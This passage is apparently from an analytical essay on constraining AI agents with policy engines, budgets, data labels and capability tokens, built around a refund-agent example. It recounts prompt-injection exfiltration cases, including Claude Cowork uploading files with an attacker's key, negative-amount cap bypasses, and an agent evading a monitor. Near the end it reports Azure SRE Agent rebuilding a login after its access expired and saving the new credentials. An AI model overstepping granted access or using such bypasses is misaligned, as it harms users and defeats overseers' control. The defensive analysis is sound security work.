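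However, it cannot determine what the shop intended. If the model writes 5,000 where the shop meant 500, the new rule is still logically sound. Comparing the rule with an earlier version would show that it permits more, but if there is no earlier version, someone who knows the shop's limit has to read the rule.

ActGov's use of Z3 has a similar limitation. Z3 can show that the rules meet the stated requirements for every combination of facts, but people still have to state the right requirements. The proof also assumes the facts are correct, including those supplied by a language model, which may get them wrong.

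In one experiment, the researchers had three models write rules for AgentDyn without the human review. Attack success stayed at or below 0.7% with all three sets of rules, but task completion ranged from 28% to 53%. On this benchmark, the models' mistakes mostly made the rules too strict. However, the benchmark could not reveal excessive permissions that none of its attacks used.

The rules were also specific to the tasks the models wrote them for. When the researchers applied ActGov's AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks. A developer who adds tools may therefore need new rules, which someone must also review.

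ToolFence's rules apply to a single request, so a person may not have time to read them. But the model that writes the initial permissions never receives the emails and web pages that the agent reads later, so instructions hidden there cannot influence those permissions. This separation gives no protection if the model misunderstands the request or if the request itself is malicious.

The guarantee also weakens once a model can grant permissions during the task, because an attacker can shape the calls that the model reviews. The guarantee then covers only permissions that the model cannot grant. For example, ToolFence automatically blocks the agent from inventing a sensitive argument such as a payment recipient.

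Developers can keep a stronger guarantee if people write the outer limits and a language model can only narrow them. Let $H$ be the set of calls that the human rules permit and $M$ the set that the model's rules permit. If the engine allows only calls in both sets, then

$$\text{allowed} = H \cap M \subseteq H$$

whatever rules the model writes. Cedar can express this arrangement because a rule that forbids a call overrides every rule that permits it. The shop could forbid all refunds of $500 or more, prevent the model from editing that rule, and leave the model to write the rest. The model might then permit a $480 refund that the customer is not owed, or block one that the customer is owed, but no rule it wrote could release $620.

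## Permitted actions that combine into harm

The $500 rule limits the size of each refund but not the number of refunds. An agent that pays 1,000 refunds of $499.99 gives away $499,990, and at one refund a second it would finish in under 17 minutes. The policy engine would be correct to allow each refund under its rule. The critics' fifth premise, that limiting what an agent can do limits the harm it can cause, therefore depends on what permitted actions can do together.

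Two more rules limit the total the agent can refund. The first allows one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price, so the shop never pays back more than its customers paid. A shop with 1,000 orders of just under $500 could still refund almost $500,000. The second caps refunds at $5,000 a day. The agent can then pay ten refunds of $499.99, but the engine blocks an eleventh until the next day, even if the shop owes the customer the money.

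The cap limits how fast the shop can lose money, but the total loss also depends on how soon someone notices. Anthropic took about three months to notice the first of its hacking incidents. A shop that took 90 days to notice fraudulent refunds could lose $450,000 under the cap, almost as much as in the first example. If someone checked the refund log every morning and stopped the agent at the first sign of fraud, the loss would be at most about $10,000.

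A cap does not help when doing each action once is enough to cause harm. Suppose the agent may also read customer files and send emails. Reading a file discloses nothing by itself, and most emails contain no customer data. But an agent that reads a customer's address and emails it to a stranger has disclosed it using two permitted actions.

### Searching for a bad state

To find such combinations before the agent runs, a developer can model the system as a set of states and the actions that lead from one state to another. Let $s_0$ be the starting state and $B$ the set of bad states. Let $\text{Reach}(s_0)$ be the set of all states that some finite sequence of permitted actions can produce from $s_0$. The system is safe, in this sense, if

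$$\text{Reach}(s_0) \cap B = \varnothing$$

The email case has four possible states, depending on whether the agent has read a customer file and whether customer data has left the shop. To avoid judging the text of each email, the developer can treat every email sent after a read as a disclosure of customer data. If the engine always permits both actions, a read followed by an email then leads to a bad state.

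If the engine applies Schneider's rule, it refuses all emails once the agent has read a file. Before the first read, sending an email doesn't change the state. The first read leads to a state in which the agent has read a file but no data has left. From there, another read doesn't change the state and the engine refuses emails, so the agent can never reach a state in which data has left.

This check is possible because the list of actions is short and the developer knows what each one does. If the list included a shell, a single command could change any fact in the model.

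Even with a short list of actions, there are soon too many sequences to check one by one. With 20 actions, there are $20^{10}$ sequences of ten steps, or about 10 trillion. A computer that checked a million a second would need about four months. But many sequences lead to the same state, so checking each state once is quicker. A model that describes the system with 20 yes-or-no facts has $2^{20}$ states, or about a million. Trying all 20 actions in each state takes about 21 million checks and covers sequences of any length.

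The refund model is too large even for that. With 1,000 orders, each either refunded or not, it has $2^{1000}$ combinations before the developer adds any amounts. An invariant, which is a property that no permitted action can break, makes the search unnecessary. Let $t$ be the total refunded so far today, which starts at zero. If the engine allows a refund of $v$ only when

$$t + v \le 5000$$

then the new total is also at most $5,000. By the same induction as before, the total stays within the cap after any number of refunds.

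The proof is correct, but the shop could still lose more than $5,000. A rule that checks only for amounts below $500 permits a refund of minus $200. If the refund tool ignores negative amounts, this request moves no money but lowers the recorded total by $200, so the agent can pay out another $200. By repeating this, the agent can pay out any sum while the recorded total never exceeds the cap. The proof limits the recorded total, so it limits the money paid out only if the two always match. The developer can fix this mismatch by requiring $v > 0$, but only after someone notices it.

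### Budgets

To enforce a budget, the engine must keep a record of earlier actions, and Cedar does not keep one. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, a policy language that extends Cedar with rules about an agent's past actions. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Dogwood's rules can check whether something happened within a given period, how many times it happened, how many different values it involved, or the total of the amounts.

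An example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* forbids a transfer if it would bring the total for the past five minutes to 3,000 or more. The engine allows two transfers of 1,000 and refuses the third. The length of the period matters as much as the amount, because an agent that transferred 2,999 every five minutes could move about 860,000 in a day.

The sample rule also has the problem with negative amounts, because it adds up whatever whole numbers the requests contain. A negative transfer would lower the total even if the transfer tool rejected it, since the engine records each request when it authorises it. Another rule would have to refuse negative amounts before the engine authorises the request.

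Agents can also make several calls at once. InfoQ describes three transfers of $2,000 that arrive together under a cap of $5,000. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when the engine checks each one, so it allows all three and $6,000 leaves the account. The engine would refuse the third if the rule added up requested transfers instead. A proof that assumed each transfer finished before the next began would not reveal this problem.

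In AWS's service, each budget also covers only one session, a series of requests with the same identifier. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the caller supplies the identifier and a new session starts a new count, so AWS warns that such a limit is not a security control against a determined caller.

For the shop, this could be a problem even if the agent cannot choose the identifier. If each customer conversation has its own session, each gets its own $5,000 budget, so 100 conversations could cost the shop $500,000 in a day. Changing the rules also ends any open sessions, and their replacements have no history, so the totals restart at zero. The shop would do better to keep one daily total in its refund database and have the refund tool check and update it in one indivisible step.

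### Rules that depend on history

Dogwood can also restrict the order of actions. One of AWS's rules permits a transfer only to an account that the agent has looked up within the past hour, so the agent cannot invent an account number. But the agent can choose which customer to look up, so if the attacker is also a customer, the agent can look up the attacker's account and then send money to it.

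Approvals can be more specific. Another AWS example permits a sale of shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares was granted within the past hour. A developer can also make each approval valid for one use. These rules help only if the agent cannot issue the approval itself.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a general version of this check. Its system, Agent-C, keeps a list of the agent's tool calls, their results and the state of the tools. Before each new call, it checks whether the list would still satisfy the specification if that call were added.

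The ban on sending email after reading a file is also a history rule, but conditions in AWS's service can cover only the past 24 hours. An agent that kept the file's contents in its memory could email them after that period, or in a new session.

The rule also fails if the engine has no record of the read. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* describes a sandbox that AWS released in October 2026 to close some of these gaps. The agent's shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic pass through four checkpoints, which all check Dogwood rules and write to one shared history. A rule can therefore block web requests after the agent reads customer data, whether through a shell command or a Python script.

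The exception is any file the user grants to the agent directly. The operating system controls access to these files, and the policy engine gets no record of the agent reading them. If the customer data is among them, the rule never takes effect. The checkpoints also add complex code to the trusted computing base. Brooker acknowledges that more code means more opportunities for bugs, and that a bug here could let an agent bypass the policy.

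History rules are also harder to analyse. Cedar's automated tools can analyse rules about single requests, but not Dogwood's conditions about the past. InfoQ reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason. A developer who adds a daily cap to a set of Cedar rules can therefore no longer use those tools to check the whole set for mistakes.

According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), a service that AWS released as a preview in December flags conflicting rules, shows which recorded calls a proposed rule would have blocked, and finds paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Finding these paths is a form of reachability analysis, but it does not show whether a sum of money stays within a cap.

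### Labels that follow data

A ban on all emails after a read would also block a harmless message about a delivery date. A more selective system can label data by its source and check the labels before the data leaves. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which does this for existing agents. Other designs, such as CaMeL, build the agent itself to keep its plan separate from its data.

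In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside vendor. The document contains hidden instructions to send internal data to an attacker. The agent reads it, reads a sensitive internal file and then tries to email someone outside the company. FORGE handles this in four steps:

1. It records each message, tool call and result as an event, and links it to the earlier events that may have influenced it.
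2. It labels the vendor document as untrusted and the internal file as sensitive.
3. It passes both labels along the links to every later event that depends on them, including the proposed email.
4. It blocks the email, because one of its rules forbids sending anything outside the company that carries both labels.

An email that depends only on the vendor document would carry one label, and FORGE would allow it. The developer writes the rules in Datalog, a database query language. Datalog suits this task because its rules can follow a chain of links of any length and its engine always reaches a decision.

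FORGE guarantees that no action the policy denies will run, assuming it intercepts every relevant action before the action takes effect and keeps an accurate record of events, links and identities. Palumbo and colleagues also assume that the policy reflects what the user wants.

FORGE cannot determine which parts of the context a model used, so it treats each message from the model as depending on everything earlier in the conversation. This avoids missing a leak, but once a conversation contains both untrusted and sensitive material, the rule blocks every later email to an outside address, including harmless ones.

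In a small first test, a GPT-4.1-mini agent with written instructions not to leak data sent top-secret merger plans to an attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, the researchers tried two policies, one of them at two security clearance levels. In five trials of each of the three set-ups, the agent leaked nothing and still sent the legitimate report every time. In a second test, five cooperating agents had to get approval before querying a database of drug labels. They made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. They reached the correct conclusion in every trial, with or without FORGE.

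Blocking an action can even help an agent finish its task. On a benchmark of airline customer service, FORGE raised the average success rate across three models from 74.7% to 81.5%, because the agents could correct themselves after a refusal. One of the models did slightly worse, however. On retail tasks, the average rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%.

The most informative test was the one that included a simple list of allowed tools for comparison. It used AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark on which Li and colleagues tested ToolFence. A language model chose the allowed tools for each task based on the user's request. The strict label policy blocked any consequential action once untrusted content had entered the context. The more selective policy checked whether the user had asked for the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. All four versions of the agent ran on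 GPT-4o and received regular reminders of the user's request.

| Protection added to the reminders | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| List of allowed tools | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, strict labels | 0.3% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, selective rules | 0.2% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

These figures count an attack as a failure if FORGE blocked every action the attack needed. The benchmark's scoring counts some blocked attempts as successes, which gives FORGE an attack success rate of 0.6% with strict labels and 0.9% with selective rules. By either measure, the list of tools stopped most of the attacks, and FORGE stopped most of those that remained. But when nobody was attacking the agent, its task completion rate was about 11 percentage points lower with the selective rules than with the list.

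Palumbo and colleagues state several limits of FORGE. It cannot control channels it does not monitor, such as a network connection that an agent's code opens directly. If one piece of software starts several tasks at once, the engine may decide before its record is complete. A language model can translate written policies into Datalog, but nothing guarantees that the translation is faithful. FORGE needs its policy before the run begins, so it cannot adapt the rules to an unexpected task.

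Labels also bring back a weakness of deny-lists. Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false, so FORGE treats a file that nobody has labelled sensitive as not sensitive, and the agent could email its contents outside the company. A developer can reverse this default by treating every file as sensitive unless someone has labelled it public, but this wrongly blocks more emails.

### Following data through a shell

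FORGE tracks calls to known tools, but a shell command can move data in ways its text does not reveal. *Tether*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities, addresses this by checking a command's effects.

The system runs each command on a temporary copy of the file system, holds back any network requests and records the command's system calls. From this record it works out a series of basic actions, such as reading, copying or uploading a file. If the policy permits every action, the system makes the changes permanent; otherwise, it discards them.

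Suppose an agent may upload a status report to an outside website but must keep a list of the company's servers confidential. The engine allows it to upload the report. The agent then overwrites the report with the server list, which the engine also allows, but the file is now labeled "sensitive". When the agent runs the same upload command again, the engine blocks it. The engine would also block the upload if the agent first copied the list through several temporary files, because each copy gets the same label. A rule based only on a history of events would have to reconstruct that chain, and could do so only for a fixed number of copies.

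The researchers also proved that their 24-rule policy meets seven safety requirements. For example, secret data never reaches an outside host, and the agent cannot gain administrator privileges after reading sensitive or untrusted data. The proofs use induction, so they cover sequences of any length. A language model helped write the proofs, but Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified every step, so a mistake by the model could not produce a false result.

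They then replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Among the runs whose actions the system could fully trace, it stopped all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier discussed earlier, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and wrongly stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. When the researchers gave it their policy as text, it wrongly stopped only 3.5% of the harmless runs but caught fewer of the attacks, 89.2%.

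The comparison probably overstates how well *Tether* works, because the researchers had refined its policy using runs from the benchmarks and the recorded attacks could not adapt to the defence. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, a system with these error rates would still stop about 47 harmless runs for each attack it caught. Some of the false alarms came from commands that search every file on the machine. Such a command opens secret files even if the agent is not looking for them, and the system has to treat the agent as having read them.

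A separate experiment tested whether the proofs' guarantees held on a real computer. An AI agent told to get past the system succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version. One gap involved hard links, which give a single file more than one name. The proofs cover the basic actions, but not mistakes in working out those actions from a command. After the researchers fixed the gaps over three versions, the success rate fell to zero. The experiment included only kinds of action that the system was designed to trace.

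### Facts the engine does not have

Budgets, history rules and labels can stop a harmful combination if the harm depends on facts the engine records, such as amounts, the order of actions, or where data came from and where it is going. For example, they can stop 1,000 small refunds, a second refund on the same order, or a confidential file leaving through a chain of copies. Osogami's limit on the number of actions is a budget that counts every action equally.

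They cannot stop a combination that is harmful because of something the engine has no record of. Suppose ten customers each falsely claim that a $480 order arrived broken. The shop's rules allow all ten refunds, $4,800 in total, because each is for a different order, none exceeds the purchase price, and the engine cannot check whether the goods were broken. The daily cap still limits the loss, so it is worth having even when the other rules seem sufficient.

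The content of an action can be just as hard to check. An agent that puts malicious code in a file it is allowed to edit breaks no rule about where data may go. *Tether* found that, among runs outside the scope of its main test, 28.2% from one benchmark and 22.1% from the other required a judgement about content, which no formal monitor can make. It suggests adding a classifier for such cases, but the guarantee would then depend on the classifier being right.

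Sometimes the engine lacks a fact only because nobody connected it to the right channel. In the AgentDojo test, the few attacks that succeeded against FORGE involved the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check. The shop's agent has the same gap if its rules cover emails but not its chat replies. A stranger posing as a customer could ask for that customer's address, and the agent could read the file and type the address into the chat.

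## Effects that pass through other systems

The stranger gets a customer's address through the shop's chat without opening the customer database, because the agent opens it. A list of what each party may do directly doesn't cover what that party can cause through another. The critics' fifth premise therefore also depends on how other systems respond to an agent's permitted actions.

### Permission and authority

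*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) explains the difference between permission and authority with two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice may read a file of user accounts and send messages to Bob. Bob may not read the file. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob obtains everything in the file, although neither program has broken a rule. Bob lacks permission to read the file but has the authority to do so, because authority includes effects caused through other programs. Miller developed the idea in his dissertation, *Robust Composition* (2006), and *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal definitions.

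Suppose the shop's list lets the refund agent add notes to an order but has no action for shipping goods. If the warehouse software ships a replacement whenever a note contains the word "replace", the agent has the authority to ship goods. The warehouse team might add that feature a year after the shop approved the list. Every proof about the policy engine would still hold, because the agent's permission would not have changed.

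An allow-list fixes an agent's permissions exactly. It also puts some limit on the agent's authority, because the agent can affect other systems only through permitted actions. To find that limit, a developer can draw an arrow from each program to everything it may use or send messages to, and follow the arrows outwards from the agent. If the drawing includes every channel and no path leads to the payroll system, the agent cannot affect it. A path shows only that the agent might affect the system, because programs along the way may not pass on what they receive. If the agent can email anyone, paths lead to almost every system, so the drawing rules out very little.

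Miller and Shapiro get a tighter limit by also examining how some of the programs behave. The payment system will send any sum to any account, but the shop may know that its refund tool repays only the card that paid for the order. In that case the agent cannot use the tool to pay a stranger.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files there. The company kept its billing records in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

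The code that wrote the output was correct, and the operating system correctly found that the compiler could write to that directory. But the compiler held two sets of rights, its own and the customer's, and could not specify which it was using. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy.

The obvious fixes did not work well. Checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and banning writes to the whole directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare then let the compiler choose between its two sets of rights, but some programs soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained 14 logical operators.

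His remedy is to pass a specific right with each request. The customer gives the compiler a token that identifies one file and permits writing to it. The compiler uses this token for the debugging output and its own token for the statistics. A customer who has no right to write to the billing file has no token for that file to give the compiler.

Miller and Shapiro find the same contrast in two Unix commands that can copy a file. The `cp` command receives two file names and opens the files itself, so it needs access to any file the user might name. The `cat` command can instead receive two files that are already open, and it could copy the data with access to nothing else.

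AI agents are often in the compiler's position. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem using $R$, the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it uses a resource for a user and

$$(\text{user}, \text{resource}) \notin R \quad \text{but} \quad (\text{agent}, \text{resource}) \in R$$

In its example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee is not allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, because it does administrative work there. An allow-list that includes "query the personnel database" permits the request.

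The shop can apply Hardy's remedy to customer addresses. When a customer logs in, the chat system gives the agent's tools a token that opens only that customer's file. The agent cannot read anyone else's address, however persuasive the request. A thief who logs in with the customer's password would still get that customer's token.

Some popular toolkits leave such checks to developers. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none of them checks the values in each call against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails. In one test, a scripted model output contained a call to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain made the change in a simulated payment system. Mellafe Zuvic's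 own gate, ScopeGate, refused the call because the account was not on the operator's list.

An early version of ScopeGate accepted a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number", because a simple comparison with the spending limit did not catch it. The corrected gate requires a finite number between zero and the limit, which would also stop the shop's refund of minus $200. In a later test, an attacking model received the gate's reasons for each refusal and adapted its attempts. None of its 29 unauthorised calls got through, but a sample that small could easily miss a rare flaw.

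*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The news site The Record reports the post's view that the traditional fixes do not apply to language models. This is true when the model itself chooses which token to use. A compiler's code can specify the token for each file, but an attacker may cause a model that holds two tokens to use the wrong one. Hardy's remedy still helps when trusted software outside the model selects the token, because the model cannot misuse a right it does not have.

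### Passing rights from agent to agent

The problem grows as more parties handle a request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the user, the company that runs the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tools. Checking that the last agent in the chain has a valid credential does not show that the user authorised this particular action.

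Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, propose a rule for such chains. In their example, an agent summarises a confidential contract and gives the formatting to a second agent. A malicious clause in the contract tells the agents to send part of the text to an outside address. Each agent holds a token that specifies a purpose, the kinds of data it may handle, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send to, and how many more times the work may be delegated. A monitor outside the model checks every action that moves data. When an agent issues a token to another agent,

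$$\text{rights}(\text{new token}) \subseteq \text{rights}(\text{issuer's token})$$

By induction, no agent in the chain can hold a right that was missing from the first token. The formatting agent's token does not include the outside address, so the monitor blocks the transfer. If the user cancels the task, the monitor also cancels every token that descends from the first.

Tran-Truong and colleagues compared DelegateGuard with a fixed list of allowed destinations. In five tests, an agent tried to send data after the user had cancelled the task. In another five, it tried to send the wrong kind of data to an approved destination. The list allowed all ten attempts, and DelegateGuard blocked them all. But DelegateGuard did no better than the list in a separate set of 26 attacks designed to stay mostly within an agent's rights, where each let three leaks through.

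All three leaks came from a code review task, in which the agent has to post comments where outsiders can read them. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that such leaks are unavoidable for any monitor that ignores the content and volume of messages. If the monitor permits a harmless comment, it must also permit one that contains a secret, because it cannot distinguish between them. A monitor that searched messages for the secret stopped every leak but also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks.

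### An approved domain in Claude Cowork

The best-documented case of this kind is the attack mentioned earlier, which used Claude Cowork to send a user's files to an outsider's Anthropic account. The security company PromptArmor discovered it, according to Willison's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (January 2026).

The file that carried the hidden instructions also contained a key to the attacker's account, and Claude used that key to upload the user's other files. The proxy that controls outgoing traffic checked only the destination, which was Anthropic's approved domain, so it let the upload through. According to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*, nobody had to approve any step. PromptArmor first demonstrated the attack on Haiku, Anthropic's weakest model, but this kind of manipulation also worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the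 company's most capable model at the time.

Anthropic describes a case in which "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The case led its engineers to treat approving a domain as allowing every function behind it, which here included uploading files to any Anthropic account.

A rule that every request must carry a right would not have stopped the attack, because the upload carried a valid right that belonged to the attacker. Miller and Shapiro's method of following arrows assumes that a program cannot gain access by reading text, but a key to an online account is text that gives access. By putting a key in a file, the attacker added an arrow from Claude to the attacker's account, and no diagram drawn in advance would have included that arrow.

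Anthropic's repair restricts which rights the agent can use. Another proxy, inside the virtual machine, passes requests to Anthropic only if they carry the token issued for that session, so it rejects requests that use the attacker's key. It also blocks instructions that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. The proxy has to be inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot tell Cowork's requests apart from other customers' requests. However, an agent that took full control of the virtual machine might be able to disable the proxy there.

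The Cowork attack used a function that Anthropic deliberately offers. GitLab warns that agents can also exploit functions that nobody meant to offer. If an agent can take over a permitted service, it gains access to everything that service can reach. OpenAI's agents reached the internet this way, through a package service. GitLab recommends blocking functions the agent never needs, such as the service's administrative controls, and letting the service contact only the software registries it serves. These measures reduce the agent's authority while keeping the service on the agent's allow-list.

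### When commands can create and share rights

The paths described so far run through existing systems, but an agent that can create files, start other agents and give them rights adds to the system as it runs. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether anyone can work out in advance what could result from such changes.

Their model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists rights, such as "read" or "own". A command checks whether certain rights are in the table and, if they are, makes changes. It can add or delete rights, and create or destroy rows and columns. For example, one command lets a file's owner share it:

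$$\text{if own} \in M[\text{owner}, \text{file}] \text{ then add read to } M[\text{friend}, \text{file}]$$

A right leaks if some sequence of commands can add it to a cell that did not contain it. Such a leak can be harmless, since commands are often meant to share files. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li give an example in which Alice owns a file that nobody can read. The only command that adds the right to read requires an owner who already has it, so that right can never leak. The right to own can leak, because Alice can create another file and become its owner.

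The question is easy to answer for this small system, but Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer it for every system. They showed that the commands can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each square of the tape is represented by a program in the table, and each program owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order. Rights represent the symbol on each square and the machine's current state. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another program. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether that will happen.

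The difficulty comes entirely from the rules, because the model leaves out what the programs compute and each command needs only a simple check. A policy engine could therefore enforce every rule perfectly even if no one could determine whether the rules will eventually give an agent a particular right.

If no command can create anything, the table cannot grow, and an algorithm can always find the answer by searching every table the commands can produce. The search may still be impractical. A table with four rows, ten columns and three kinds of right has 40 cells, each with eight possible combinations of rights, which gives

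$$8^{40} = 2^{120} \approx 10^{36}$$

possible tables. Harrison and colleagues also found an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, though they considered such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li later found an error in that part of the paper, which had assumed that deletions could be ignored, and corrected the proof. A ban on deletions does not make the general problem solvable, according to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of lecture slides.

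The theorem means only that the question is undecidable for some sets of rules, and a designer can choose others. Miller and Shapiro complain that people often take it to mean that nobody can ever decide the question. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, notes that Jones, Lipton and Snyder published a system in the same year for which an algorithm finds the answer in time proportional to the system's size. DelegateGuard's rule that rights can only narrow is also easy to analyse. An agent can start many others, but none of them can receive a right that the first agent lacks.

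### Action sets that can grow

A developer who claims to have a fixed action list must check whether any permitted action changes the list. "Install a tool," for example, gives the agent access to whatever tools it can find. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that counted 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026. They add that agents increasingly discover and combine tools as they work instead of using one fixed set.

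Writing a file can also change the list if the file contains the agent's settings. The new settings may not take effect until the next session, so the list can be fixed during each run and still grow from one run to the next. Anthropic warns of a similar problem with an agent's memory, where an attacker's instructions would load every time the agent starts. Those instructions would not add permissions, but they could keep pushing the agent to misuse the ones it has.

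An agent that can start other agents has a fixed set of actions only if the new agents' permissions count as part of its own. Suppose the shop's refund agent can start a general assistant that has a shell. The refund agent's list does not include a shell, but the agent can ask the assistant to run a command. The shop can prevent this by requiring every new agent to work within the refund agent's permissions, as DelegateGuard does.

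What a listed tool does can also change without any action by the agent. Anthropic points out that a developer can read the code of a locally installed tool and keep using the same version, whereas the operator of a remote tool can change what it does at any time after the developer approves it. The policy engine continues to allow calls to the changed tool because its name is still on the list.

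Mellafe Zuvic would go further and exclude from a policy anything derived from a model's output, even output produced before the agent went into use. That would exclude *ActGov*, in which a model drafts the rules and people review and freeze them. The stricter requirement removes one way for an attacker to influence the policy, but a list can be fixed without meeting it. Once people have approved *ActGov*'s rules and the agent cannot change them, they are as fixed as handwritten ones, though they may contain mistakes the reviewers missed.

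### How far better engineering closes the gap

Supporters of fixed lists can reply that developers can reduce the gap between permission and authority. Miller and Shapiro argue that small, carefully written programs can limit the effects of large, untrusted ones. For example, an agent might reach a file only through a small program that forwards its requests until the owner switches the program off. After that, the agent may still send requests, but it no longer has any authority over the file.

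Narrow interfaces could prevent the shop's problem with the warehouse. The agent could choose an order note from four fixed options instead of writing its own, so the shop would only have to check how the warehouse software responds to those four. Scoped credentials, which work only for a particular purpose or session, would limit the agent to one customer's file. The shop could also verify that the refund tool repays only the original card.

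These measures work, but they add software that must itself be correct. Anthropic reports that the established isolation software in its products held up, but the proxy it wrote for Cowork failed. Narrow interfaces often require such custom code. Scoped credentials also depend on the service that checks them. GitLab reports that the package service that OpenAI's agents attacked issued new tokens without checking the signatures on old ones, which let an agent turn read-only access into administrator access.

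People can also grant too many permissions. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside destination to the initial permissions for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, even though the monitor worked exactly as before. Surapani and colleagues call limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions a major unsolved problem. Miller and Shapiro's analysis also leaves out covert channels, through which programs pass information in ways their designers did not intend, such as through the timing of their actions.

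The largest remaining gap involves systems the developer doesn't control and people who act on what an agent tells them. A fixed list limits harm, as the fifth premise claims, but a developer can't work out how much harm remains possible without knowing how others will respond to the permitted actions. The shop can calculate its largest possible loss from refunds because it controls the refund tool and the daily cap. It can't calculate its largest possible loss from an email to a supplier, because the supplier's software may treat the message as an order for 10,000 lamps.

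## What restriction costs in usefulness

The shop could rule out an accidental order for 10,000 lamps by removing email from the refund agent's list. If the shop kept removing actions, the agent would eventually be unable to do any harm, but also unable to do any work. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that for a sufficiently powerful AI, no point in between is both safe and useful.

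### The "safe but useless" argument

On the book's website, in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, they imagine burying an AI's computers in a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them. Such an AI would be safe but useless. Its developers might instead let it talk to one person, Alice, and hope to get new technology through her. Alice would then have to carry out many steps that she does not fully understand, so the AI would in effect have arms and legs. The argument has four premises:

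1. An AI is useful only if it affects the world.
2. Developers want superintelligent AI for feats that no human can achieve.
3. People cannot verify that such an AI's inventions do only what it claims.
4. Any channel that lets an AI do good also lets it do harm.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers who start to use such an AI lose the safety that confinement gave them, unless the AI itself aims for good outcomes. Alice can follow all her rules and still build something harmful. The argument doesn't depend on the AI talking her into releasing it, as readers often assume, though Yudkowsky and Soares think a clever AI probably could.

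A policy engine would not help. It could perfectly enforce a list whose only entry is "send text to Alice", but the AI could use that entry like a shell, with Alice carrying out the commands. The AI's authority would then include whatever Alice is willing and able to do.

The third premise matters most. It is plausible for open-ended research by a model that far surpasses its users, such as designing a drug whose effects would take years to test. It is false for the refund agent, because an employee can check any refund against the order. The shop only needs the agent to make thousands of decisions that its staff could make themselves. The refund tool can still pay a fraudster, but the rules limit the loss.

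The argument also does not apply to some advanced research whose results are hard to find but easy to check. If Lean accepts a proof, mathematicians can rely on it without trusting the model that wrote it, as long as they check that it proves the right statement.

An agent can act through people without being superintelligent. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026) describes an early test of Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft product that investigates faults in cloud systems and can act on them. When its temporary access to the code-hosting site GitHub expired, the agent read its own source code, reconstructed the login procedure and prompted a researcher to complete the login, the one step it could not take alone. It then saved the new credentials for later use, with no attacker involved at any point.

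### Limits that leave reasoning free

Brooker would answer that developers have to trade flexibility for safety only if they put the limits inside the agent. Conventional automation follows fixed steps, which makes it cheap and predictable, but a single change in a data format can stop it. An agent can adapt to such a change even when its tool calls are limited, because the limit doesn't affect its reasoning. With the $500 limit in place, the refund agent can still make sense of a rambling complaint or find an order from a vague description.

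However, the agent's reasoning is useful only if the list includes an action that carries out its conclusion. An agent that correctly works out that a customer is owed $620 still cannot pay it without such an action. Brooker also focuses on what agents do and says less about what they tell people, which is what worries Yudkowsky and Soares. His answer works well for refunds but does not address the research case.

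### How CaMeL fixes the plan

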